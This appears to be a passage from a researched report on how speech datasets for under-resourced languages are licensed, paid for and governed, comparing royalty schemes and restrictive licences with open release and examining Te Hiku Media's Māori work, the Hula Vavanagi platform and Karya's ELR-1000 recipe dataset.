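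| Esethu | A fund for new recordings | The two companies behind the dataset | The companies have to find out |
| Mozilla Data Collective | The provider | The provider | Download records, tagged files, reports from users |
| Karya | Workers, if Karya resells | Karya | Workers have to rely on Karya's accounts |

### Catching a company that breaks the terms

A company that trains a model on 51 hours of Dholuo leaves little evidence of having done so, because nobody can inspect the finished model and list which recordings were used to train it. The Māori critics of Whisper had the same problem, since only OpenAI could check what data it had used.

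Mozilla Data Collective does more than most to deal with this. Downloaders must have an account and agree to a contract, and since October 2025 these requirements have also applied to Common Voice. The Mozilla Foundation lists watermarking and user-specific tagging among the safeguards. If each copy carries a different hidden mark, a leaked file can be traced to the person who downloaded it. That would help when someone reposts a dataset, but not when they train on it privately.

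Providers also have to enforce their own terms. Under Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025), the licence is a contract between the provider and the user only. Mozilla may monitor users but has no duty to, and the provider gives up any claim against Mozilla over a user's breach. Lewis-Jong told Cullen that the platform has lawyers in several countries and a takedown procedure, but that nothing can rule out bad actors entirely. A small university centre in Kisumu would still have to pay its own lawyers to pursue a company in California.

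The penalty under NOODL looks weak too. A user who breaks the terms loses the right to use the data, but gets it back by correcting the violation within 30 days. A company that trained without paying might therefore be able to correct the violation by paying only what it originally owed, which would be a weak deterrent if few companies get caught.

Regulation could make it harder to use recordings secretly. In the EU, companies that offer general-purpose AI models must now publish a summary of their training data, though the summary may well leave out a dataset this small.

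### Has anyone received a royalty?

There seems to be no public record of any speaker receiving a royalty under these schemes, or of any dataset owner receiving a licence fee. DhoNam's page reports no partnerships, and Esethu's figures are projections. Cullen's interview contains no sales figures, but Mozilla Data Collective had been selling data for only five weeks when it was published in September 2026. NaijaVoices, a collection of more than 1,800 hours of speech in Nigerian languages, is free for research. For commercial use, its makers at Lanafrica require agreements that support the communities, but they haven't published any sums.

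Some fees may not be public, since companies often keep prices confidential, and most of these schemes are less than two years old. These explanations are less convincing for Karya, which promised royalties in about 2024 and publishes its wages to the nearest ten thousand dollars, but does not publish a royalty total.

One likely reason is that the recordings from Vaani, Karya's biggest speech project, were meant for open release, which left Karya nothing to resell. Nobody buys a licence for data they can download for free, so a funder who insists on open release rules out royalties, even if speakers were told to expect them.

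### One dataset, three sales

Suppose 1,000 speakers each record an hour at the Kenyan rate of $15. The dataset's owner promises them a quarter of all later fees, split equally, then sells the dataset to a Kenyan start-up for $20,000, a Chinese company for $40,000 and an American one for $60,000. All these numbers are invented except the $15.

| Terms | Who pays | Total fees | Speakers' share | Each speaker |
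|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of every sale | All three | $120,000 | $30,000 | $30 |
| NOODL, with the same quarter | The American company | $60,000 | $15,000 | $15 |
| Esethu | The Chinese and American companies | $100,000 | Nothing directly | $0 |
| CC0 or CC BY | Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |

On the first row, a speaker earns $5, then $10, then $15 from three sales, which raises her total pay from $15 to $45. The gain depends on those sales, which may take years. If each transfer costs a dollar, fees take a tenth of the extra $30. Some people will have changed their phone numbers or died, and the owner has to find them or decide what happens to their money. CIPIT promotes a "split sheet", on which contributors agree their percentages at the start, but somebody still has to make a thousand small payments.

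The owner could instead pay every speaker $20 at the start. That would cost an extra $5,000, and the speakers would have the money whether or not anyone bought the dataset. A 25% royalty would pay them more only once sales passed $20,000.

In the table, Esethu looks worst for the speakers, but the $100,000 would pay for more work. If each new hour of transcribed speech costs $100 in all, the money would buy 1,000 hours. At the Kenyan rates of $15 for speaking and $38 for transcribing each hour, workers would earn $53,000 of the $100,000. This is more than the $30,000 in royalties, but they would have to do new work for it, and most of them might not be the original speakers.

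A royalty makes most sense as protection against the unlikely case where a dataset turns out to be very valuable and the speakers get none of the profit.

### Why many projects still choose openness

Some small developers can build something only if the data is free and has no conditions. If terms must be negotiated, a student in Accra has to find the provider, explain her plans and wait for a reply from a centre with two staff. Large companies have lawyers for this, so the paperwork may put off the people the restrictions are supposed to help.

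Restrictive licences also make datasets hard to combine. Anyone who adapts DhoNam must share the result on NOODL's terms, and anyone who adapts the isiXhosa recordings must share the result on Esethu's non-commercial terms. A student who wanted to publish one training set for both languages probably couldn't comply with both licences. The problem would be much worse with twenty African languages under ten custom licences.

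An open dataset can also outlast the institution that made it, because thousands of people may hold copies. This matters for a language with few speakers left. Mozilla Data Collective's terms allow it to close at any time without notice, and a university centre can lose its funding.

Funders have their own reasons to want open release. A foundation doesn't want to pay for the same hours of speech twice, and a public agency can argue that the public should have what it paid for. According to Okorie, the bodies that fund African datasets typically require release under CC0. The University of Ghana still owns its part of WAXAL, but the whole collection is under an open licence, as Google's *Introducing WAXAL* explains, so the university can't stop a company that follows the terms from using the recordings.

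A language can also be left out of mainstream tools. Meta could train Omnilingual ASR on Common Voice without asking anyone. A team covering 1,600 languages is unlikely to negotiate a scholarship fund for each language, and may leave out those that require one. Dholuo speakers who want dictation on their phones would then lose out because of a decision that a few dozen people made in a workshop. Some community projects choose open release anyway. In Puno, Huaman and colleagues decided on CC0 before their campaign started collecting speech.

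### Who gains most from open data

Open licences give a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company the same rights, but Tarkowski argues that this equality is only formal. The company has the computers, engineers and customers to turn a dataset into a product within months, and may take the market while a local firm is still looking for funding. Okorie adds that the communities that created the datasets "end up paying for products" built on them. Advocates of openness objected that the NOODL licence would restrict something everyone should share. Omino replied that African communities do want to share, but that openness as it now works is harming them.

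The unequal starting point is clear. The harm to local firms is plausible, but Tarkowski gives no example of an African speech company that lost its market this way, and some evidence suggests that openness can help small teams. Huaman and colleagues used models that Meta had given away, and one graphics card, to build a Quechua speech recogniser that needs about 2 gigabytes of memory instead of 30. It got about 2% of words wrong on sentences read aloud, against 27% for Meta's largest model, although Meta's did better on radio and social media clips. The team gained a lot from openness, but only because Meta chose to share its models, which it might not do next time.

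Restrictions can also lead to more sharing when a community would otherwise release nothing. Rajab and colleagues report that an earlier project in Namibia collected over 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga with English translations, but never released them because it had no licence that would benefit the people who made them.

The NOODL and Esethu licences already meet part of the case for openness, because both are free for researchers in Africa and for African companies. They don't solve the problem of combining datasets, though a widely used standard set of tiered terms would help. The licences give a community real bargaining power only where a company wants data in its language badly enough to negotiate. That might be true for isiXhosa, which has about eight million native speakers, but it probably isn't for Mada.

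Funders could make the biggest difference at little cost by no longer requiring CC0 for every project and letting each project's speakers choose the licence, after someone has explained what they would lose either way. Some will want their language on every phone as soon as possible, and others will first want a say in how their recordings are used.

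## What does each approach do for the language and its community?

A licence can give speakers a say in who uses their recordings, but most communities want more than that. They may want software that understands them, local people who can build it, or grandchildren who speak the language. A project can achieve one of these and fail at the others, so it helps to consider three outcomes separately. Tool quality is how well the software works. Control and skills covers who decides what happens to the data and whether local people can build and maintain the software. Everyday use is how much people speak the language at home, at work and with their children.

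Māori offers the most evidence on all three, because a Māori broadcaster and several large companies have built software for the same language.

### A radio archive and a ten-day competition

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in Kaitaia, a poor rural town in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs to five local tribes and has recorded its programmes since 1990, including long interviews with elders. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) describes a 2013 meeting at which elders and other native speakers started the station's move to digital technology. The station then built its own website for the archive, because uploading the recordings to Google or Facebook would have given those companies rights over them. An online archive matters to these tribes because 84% of their members live outside the region.

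In 2016 Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs the Te Hiku station, began interviewing Māori speakers in their nineties. He wanted to publish each interview with a transcript that learners could use to look up words. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that few people knew Māori well enough to transcribe the elders, and that a speech recogniser would need transcribed speech to learn from before it could help. But many learners could read Māori aloud, so Te Hiku prepared sentences that covered the sounds of the language and asked people to record themselves reading them.

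Te Hiku Media first tried to collect recordings from elders, but there weren't enough of them. In 2018 it held a competition, offering $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings, and contacted every Māori community group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams. One teacher recorded 4,000 phrases. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had supplied 310 hours of speech, an average of just over seven minutes each, which is about the same as Common Voice's Catalan volunteers. The prize worked out at roughly $16 per hour of audio, close to the Kenyan rate, but only one group won it, so nearly everyone else was unpaid.

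Te Hiku promised to act as kaitiaki, or guardian, of the recordings. The teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, remembered the promise as including the words "you still own your audio". Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, thought only a Māori organisation could have drawn such a response. Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt a free Mozilla speech model, and its first recogniser was 86% accurate.

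### Lionbridge's offer and Karaitiana Taiuru's dissent

In August 2018 Te Hiku publicly opposed another recording project, in which Lionbridge, a multinational translation company, wanted to pay Māori speakers to help develop speech recognition. Jones objected that American corporations wanted to translate apps into Indigenous languages and sell them back to speakers of those languages, according to 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational's forays* (2018). Lionbridge replied that technology often left out minority languages, that its work was important for the future of Māori, and that it was entirely against cultural appropriation. Jones didn't believe that the company understood or cared about Māori principles.

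Te Hiku had itself offered a cash prize, so its quarrel with Lionbridge was about who would keep the recordings and earn from them. Lionbridge's offer was still better than scraping, since people could refuse it and would be paid. But a speaker who accepted probably could not have stopped a later use she disliked.

Karaitiana Taiuru, the Māori ethicist who later criticised Whisper, took neither side in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, which praises Te Hiku's work but says it had a conflict of interest because it was competing with a larger company to build the same kind of software. Taiuru also asks how anyone can colonise a public language. Māori has been an official language since 1987, and the government budgeted just under $99 million in 2018 to promote Māori language and culture. No person or tribe owns the language, and campaigners have spent decades trying to get everyone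 to use it. Taiuru adds that Māori businesses had themselves charged for dictionaries, and few people objected until a company threatened a Māori-owned one.

The conflict of interest was real, but it doesn't show that Te Hiku's objection was wrong. Te Hiku let Māori developers use its tools for free, which Lionbridge had not offered to do. The public-language argument is a better answer to the idea that outsiders can steal Māori than to the complaint about recordings. Anyone may learn and speak Māori, but a company that holds a thousand hours of people's voices can do things with them that the speakers can't. Taiuru makes the same point with a traditional story in which Māui traps his aunt's voice in a calabash and uses it to call the wind after she has refused to help him. Taiuru's post begins by calling Māori voice recognition a form of colonisation whoever builds it, which is hard to reconcile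 with its conclusion that nobody can colonise the language.

The official view is still that the language belongs to the public. Tukaki (2026), in *Te Reo Māori Belongs to Aotearoa*, reports the Māori Language Commission's message that the annual language week is for the whole country. This is compatible with Te Hiku's position, because a country can share a language without sharing every recording of it.

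### How good is Te Hiku's recogniser?

People usually quote the accuracy figures from NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, which reports that the tool transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and mixed Māori and English with 82%. If accuracy means the share of words that are right, the tool gets about one word in twelve wrong in Māori and more than one in six in mixed speech. NVIDIA made the software and chips Te Hiku used, so it had a reason to publicise a good result.

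Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, give a fuller account from inside Te Hiku. They built their own test from the archive using 37 speakers, and gave the most weight to four born before 1930 who learned Māori with little influence from English. The error rate on this test fell from 27% to 10% over successive versions of the recogniser. Over a similar period, Te Hiku's training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000.

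As Te Hiku's recogniser improved on the elders' speech, it got worse on FLEURS, a public test that developers use for many languages. Duncan and colleagues argue that FLEURS is a poor test of Māori. Its Māori recordings have only four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation, reading sentences translated from Wikipedia. The translator described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. The only sentences that mention Māori people are about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. Radford and colleagues used FLEURS to measure Whisper's 38.5% error rate, so some of those errors may be faults in the test.

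Te Hiku's own test also has problems. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that it favours the Māori of the far north. They don't release it, to protect the community's control of the data, so outsiders can't check the 10% figure without Te Hiku's help. As the recogniser got better at the elders' speech, it got slightly worse at mixed speech and the speech of younger first-language speakers. Te Hiku accepted that loss because its main aim was to restore the elders' sound. It deliberately put the speech that learners hope to acquire ahead of the speech of the people most likely to use the tool. A company trying to satisfy the most customers would probably have chosen differently.

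### A better score that Te Hiku rejected

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which local control changed a tool. In the far north, many native speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", though they still spell it with "wh". Te Hiku's engineers had trained a new version of the tool to cope better when one speaker interrupts another, and its error rate had fallen. But the language specialists who read its transcripts found that it now mishandled the northern pronunciation. It wrote *whakamua* (ahead) as *haka mua*, which begins with the word for a dance and makes no sense.

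The specialists refused to release it. They accepted another new fault, confusion between the small words *ko* and *kua*, because the resulting sentences were still grammatical. The team suspected that the northern problem came from 930 extra hours of English, in which the sound "h" almost always goes with the letter "h". They added about 90 hours from the public recording campaign, which had drawn speakers from around the country, and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English. The northern problem went away and the error rate fell again.

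A team that watched only the error rate would have released the faulty version. Catching the problem took people who knew how their own region speaks and had the authority to delay a release. An outside company could hire such people, but it would also have to let them overrule the engineers.

### Where the Māori work stands in 2026

Te Hiku's speech recogniser now powers Kaituhi, an online transcription service. Around 20 Māori radio stations share their programmes on Te Hiku's platform, and each station decides what to make available. Te Hiku has also released Rongo, a pronunciation app that ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes as an attempt to restore the native sound of the language. Nine of the eleven people on Te Hiku's data science team are Indigenous, according to Leoni and colleagues.

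Some of these skills have reached other communities. A researcher in the Cook Islands, where people speak a related language, used Te Hiku's Māori data and only tens of hours of local audio to build a speech recogniser that was about 70% accurate. *Text-to-speech on Edge Devices for te Reo Māori and 'Ōlelo Hawaiʻi* (Keith, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) describes work with Hawaiian partners on synthetic voices that run on small devices. According to the IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, the wider programme, Papa Reo, aims to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools while keeping control of their data.

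Te Hiku also sets conditions when it works with others. Its work with RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, includes a ban on reusing the material beyond what the two agreed and a review of how well the tools handle dialects and old names. RNZ reports that the government's seven-year grant for Papa Reo began in 2020, so the money should run out around the end of 2026 or during 2027.

The University of Waikato has followed Te Hiku's example in another region. Te Taka Keegan's team recorded a well-known local speaker reading thousands of sentences and built a synthetic voice that is hard to tell from hers, according to the university's *A voice for the future*. IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) explains that regional voices matter because ChatGPT writes Māori fluently, but in the standard form that schools teach and national television uses. Keegan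 has not released the voice publicly. He is discussing with three tribes how they could become its guardians, and a Wellington company has donated a year of hosting and computing, IEEE Spectrum reports.

The worries Te Hiku raised about Lionbridge persist. In June 2026, *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reported Māori experts' warnings that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections.

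### Vavanagi: 12,000 sentences for less than $20

Few communities have a radio archive or a government grant to draw on. In Papua New Guinea, for example, some members of a Hula WhatsApp group had been discussing the slow work of translating the Bible and wondered whether AI could speed it up. That would need a large set of sentences in both English and Hula, so one member, who had a technical background but wasn't a web developer, used AI coding assistants to build a platform for collecting them.

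In the system Olewale and colleagues describe, an administrator loads English sentences, and members of the group translate them and can add a voice recording. Four reviewers, who already ran the WhatsApp language group, approve each translation or send it back with comments. The 77 translators finished the first 2,000 sentences in two weeks and the next 1,500 in three days. They have produced 12,124 sentence pairs, and reviewers approved 91% of sentences at the first attempt. The technology, including the web address, has cost less than $20.

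The money for translators comes from community members who live in towns, who tend to earn more and speak Hula less. Each gives between 10 and 100 kina to a prize pool, which pays villagers 0.10 kina a sentence. At that rate the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina (about $300), which a few dozen donors could cover, and the average translator would have earned about $4. That is very little, but the donors and translators belong to the same community, and nobody outside it profits from the low rate.

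Vavanagi has collected text quickly and kept control of it, but it hasn't yet produced a working tool. Olewale and colleagues plan to train a translation system first and then a speech recogniser, and they imagine people using an app to trade at markets. The collection is still small for that purpose. If someone read every sentence aloud at six seconds each, as in the Kenyan project, it would produce about 20 hours of speech, and developers usually want several hundred. The platform also requires typing, which keeps out elders who seldom write Hula. The team plans to let elders speak and have younger people type what they say, since older members know the language better and younger ones are more used to phones.

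### ELR-1000: $8.68 a recipe

In eastern India, Karya paid 368 women and 26 men to record 1,060 traditional recipes in ten languages (Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues, 2025, *ELR-1000*). Karya designed the task and the app, and hired one local coordinator for each language. Contributors photographed each step as they cooked, then added text or a spoken explanation. The coordinator checked each recipe, and Karya paid $8.68 for it.

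Most people submitted between two and five recipes and earned $17.50 to $43.50. The average was about $23, several times what a typical Hula translator would have earned. The recipes cost about $9,200 in total and include 46 hours of audio, or $200 per hour recorded. That is more than 13 times the Kenyan rate, although the price also covers photographs, writing and cooking. At Karya's advertised $5 an hour, the $8.68 paid for each recipe would cover about an hour and three quarters of a woman's time, but Joshi and colleagues don't report how long a recipe took.

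Paying the same for every dish seemed unfair because some needed much more work than others, but paying less for a simple dish would have implied that it was worth less. Karya kept the flat fee and required a minimum number of steps. Some communities were also suspicious about sharing traditional knowledge, and the coordinators had to explain what Karya would do with it.

So the project was good at getting money to women with few other ways to earn it, but it did much less to give them control. Karya chose the subject and the languages and released the dataset for AI developers to use. Joshi and colleagues hope that the recipes will preserve knowledge for future generations, but they describe no recipe book, app or archive for the villages. The contributors learned to use Karya's app, which could help them get more work from Karya.

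In their main test, Joshi and colleagues asked six existing AI models to translate three recipes from each language into English. Without help, most models wrote smooth English that bore little relation to the recipe. Star fruit became bamboo shoot, and silkworm in Bodo recipes became mushrooms or other meat. When Joshi and colleagues added background on the language, sample translations and advice on cultural terms, every model improved, some dramatically. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Joshi and colleagues warn that about 100 recipes per language may be enough to test a model but too few to improve one.

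### What became of outside-led datasets

Outside-led projects release software more often than community-run ones. Microsoft has added Māori to its free translator, and Meta has released Omnilingual ASR. In October 2023 the media-monitoring company Isentia launched Māori speech recognition and live translation, according to Scoop's *Language Accessibility Drives Speech Recognition Innovation From Isentia*. Isentia's customers are organisations that monitor their own media coverage, so the product may never reach Māori households.

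Other datasets have mainly served researchers. The Marathi recordings from Amale and Kolhapur were used in a speech recognition contest, and a translation project reused some of the Ghanaian team's Ewe audio. Reuse like this can lead to better tools later, but a speaker in Keta can't use a dataset to dictate a message. A few projects seem to have stalled. The Namibian project never released its Oshindonga sentences, and most recording in Cameroon stopped after the last payment.

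Evidence that people use the finished tools is much harder to find. In *Saving te reo Māori*, Microsoft says it hopes the translator will support efforts to revive the language, and its *Preserving cultural heritage one language at a time* includes a photograph of a ten-year-old using it. Neither account reports how many people use the translator each week, or whether they are Māori speakers, learners or officials who need a translated notice. Te Hiku's research papers don't include such figures either, so the gap isn't limited to companies.

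Outside tools can also help indirectly, when others adapt them. The Puno team adapted Meta's free model to Quechua, as Te Hiku had adapted Mozilla's to Māori, and each adaptation made the model much more useful to speakers.

### Is anyone speaking the language more?

| Project | Tool quality | Control and skills | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media | Measured: errors fell from 27% to 10% on its own test | Described in detail: own platform, mostly Indigenous team, power to delay releases | Not measured |
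| Vavanagi | No tool yet | Described: members run the platform and govern the data | Not measured |
| ELR-1000 | Measured, but for other companies' models | Some training; Karya runs the project | Not measured |
| Microsoft Translator in Māori | Asserted by Microsoft | Microsoft controls the tool | Hoped for |

None of these projects has shown that it led people to speak their language more. Such an effect would be hard to see in national statistics, partly because the figures depend heavily on how fluency is defined. IEEE Spectrum reports that 4.3% of New Zealanders speak Māori fluently, while Duncan and colleagues put highly proficient speakers at 1.5%, a gap far larger than the change an app is likely to cause.

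Even a clear rise in the number of Māori speakers would be hard to credit to software such as Te Hiku's speech recogniser, which arrived amid other efforts to support the language. Māori families and activists have been founding immersion schools since the 1970s, and the state now spends heavily on Māori broadcasting and education.

Software may not address the main obstacle to passing on a language. Moselen (2024), in *The Potential Role of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Early Te Reo Māori*, notes that 34% of Māori adults are fluent, but only a small proportion speak the language fluently at home with their children. She attributes this gap to the trauma of language loss, structural barriers and the low value society places on Māori. For much of the past, schools shamed and beat children for speaking the language. A transcription tool doesn't undo that history, and parents who already speak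 Māori don't need one to talk to their young children.

Software could still help learners. A tribe member in Auckland can now listen to elders from home whom she could never have met. Cam Swaison-Whaanga, whose company is building a pronunciation app on Te Hiku's technology, says that students no longer have to feel shy about speaking in front of a class. This is plausible, but he is describing a product he sells, and nobody has published a comparison of learners who used it with learners who didn't.

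The evidence suggests that Vavanagi hasn't solved the problem of Hula speakers using Tok Pisin, the country's common language, in place of Hula. Reviewers noticed many Tok Pisin loanwords, such as *ketolo* for kettle, and reported that teenagers in the village often speak Tok Pisin to each other, although they understand their parents' Hula. Olewale and colleagues think the platform raises the language's prestige among the young, but the only survey they report asked eight translators whether the website was easy to use.

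### Harms that people report

Poor machine output is the best-documented harm. In an article on Scoop, Jones argues that 50% accuracy for Māori is "just unacceptable", and that harming a language can be worse than doing nothing. He worries that learners may copy a mispronounced place name because the machine sounded confident. Several studies have measured such errors, including the invented recipes in ELR-1000 and the mistakes in FLEURS. The claim that learners pick up these errors and pass them on is an assertion. It seems likely for a language that many people learn from books and screens, and much less likely for one that children still learn from their parents.

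Pressure towards one dialect comes from more than one source. Large companies train on whatever text is most common, which for Māori is the standard form. But Te Hiku's test favours the far north, and a learner from Waikato who used only Te Hiku's tools might drift towards northern speech. This is partly why Keegan wants each tribe to be able to make its own voice. 1News reports that Keegan sees the project as supporting Te Hiku's work.

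Transcription also removes differences that speakers can hear. When Te Hiku's tool works correctly, it spells "hakarongo" as *whakarongo*, so the transcript doesn't record the northern pronunciation heard in the audio. Māori speakers chose that spelling rule themselves, and a shared spelling makes old recordings easier to search. In ELR-1000, some contributors wrote in the Latin alphabet, although most translation software for their languages expected Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Karya accepted both scripts. Requiring one would have made the data more consistent but excluded some of the women.

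In *Te Reo Māori Revitalisation and Adaption with AI*, Taiuru argues that colonisation had changed Māori long before AI. Elders used deep traditional knowledge that made their speech sound like riddles to many of today's fluent speakers. On this view, software that copies modern Māori accurately would preserve a language that has already lost some of that knowledge. Te Hiku's emphasis on speakers born before 1930 is partly a response to the same worry.

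Taiuru also predicted that licensed interpreters and native speakers would lose the most from automation, because they add something human that a computer couldn't at the time. There are no published figures on this for Māori. Isentia's live translation and Microsoft's translator could replace some paid work, and Kaituhi could replace some paid transcription, even though a Māori organisation runs it. But there were already too few skilled transcribers for Te Hiku's archive, so a tool that does the routine part may leave them with more work they find worthwhile. Cheap translation could also lead organisations to publish far more in Māori, which someone would have to check. Interpreters in courts and hospitals seem safer for now, since a system that gets one word in twelve wrong isn't fit for either.

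### Good governance or a head start?

Te Hiku is often cited as proof that a community can build its own speech technology, but it had advantages that few communities share. It began with decades of recordings. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists $15 million in funding among Te Hiku's achievements in machine learning. Even if those are New Zealand dollars, that is about US$9 million, roughly four times the Gates Foundation's grant for 18 African languages. Te Māngai Pāho, which funds Māori broadcasting, also offers Te Hiku up to $850,000 for regional news. Many Māori can read their language, so the competition could rely on people reading aloud, which would have failed with the Ewe speakers in Ghana. Māori also resembles English in its alphabet and some of its sounds, so tools designed for English adapt to it fairly well.

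Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organises a network of Indigenous AI researchers, told the Pulitzer Center that most other communities are too small for such "happy accidents" to happen. Encouraged by Te Hiku, Michael Running Wolf and Caroline Running Wolf began work on Makah, a language from the Pacific coast of North America. Makah has about a dozen speakers, and a single word can express a whole English sentence, so their job is much harder than Te Hiku's, however well they govern the project.

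Vavanagi is the closest thing to a test of governance without the other advantages. Its members built a collection quickly, at almost no cost, and kept control of it, but they have no recogniser, and their plans depend on getting far more speech. Large companies have plenty of money and engineers but little community control. They have released many tools, which they can change or withdraw without asking the speakers. These cases suggest that whether a tool exists depends largely on money, data and technical skill, while governance determines what the tool is for and who can stop it.

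That division is a little too neat, because governance also helped Te Hiku get its resources. Its tribes let it digitise the archive, and speakers trusted it with their voices. The government's data science fund also backed its Papa Reo programme, the only project in the fund led by a community instead of a university. Trust may explain some of the 310 hours too, but Pashto volunteers also recorded a great deal for a collection that any company can download, so guardianship isn't the only way to motivate people to record.

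The head start may also matter less than it did in 2018. The Puno team needed one graphics card and Meta's free model, and the Hula platform needed one member with some technical knowledge and AI coding assistants. Recording and transcribing enough speech is still expensive, and AI can only draft a transcript that a speaker then has to correct.

We also mostly hear about the community projects that survived. People are unlikely to publish a paper about a project that ended because its only programmer moved away or its committee argued until everyone lost interest. Outside-led projects have the same bias, but they usually have a funder who expects a report. Nobody has counted how many community-run projects failed, so Te Hiku and Vavanagi show that such projects can work, but not how often they do.
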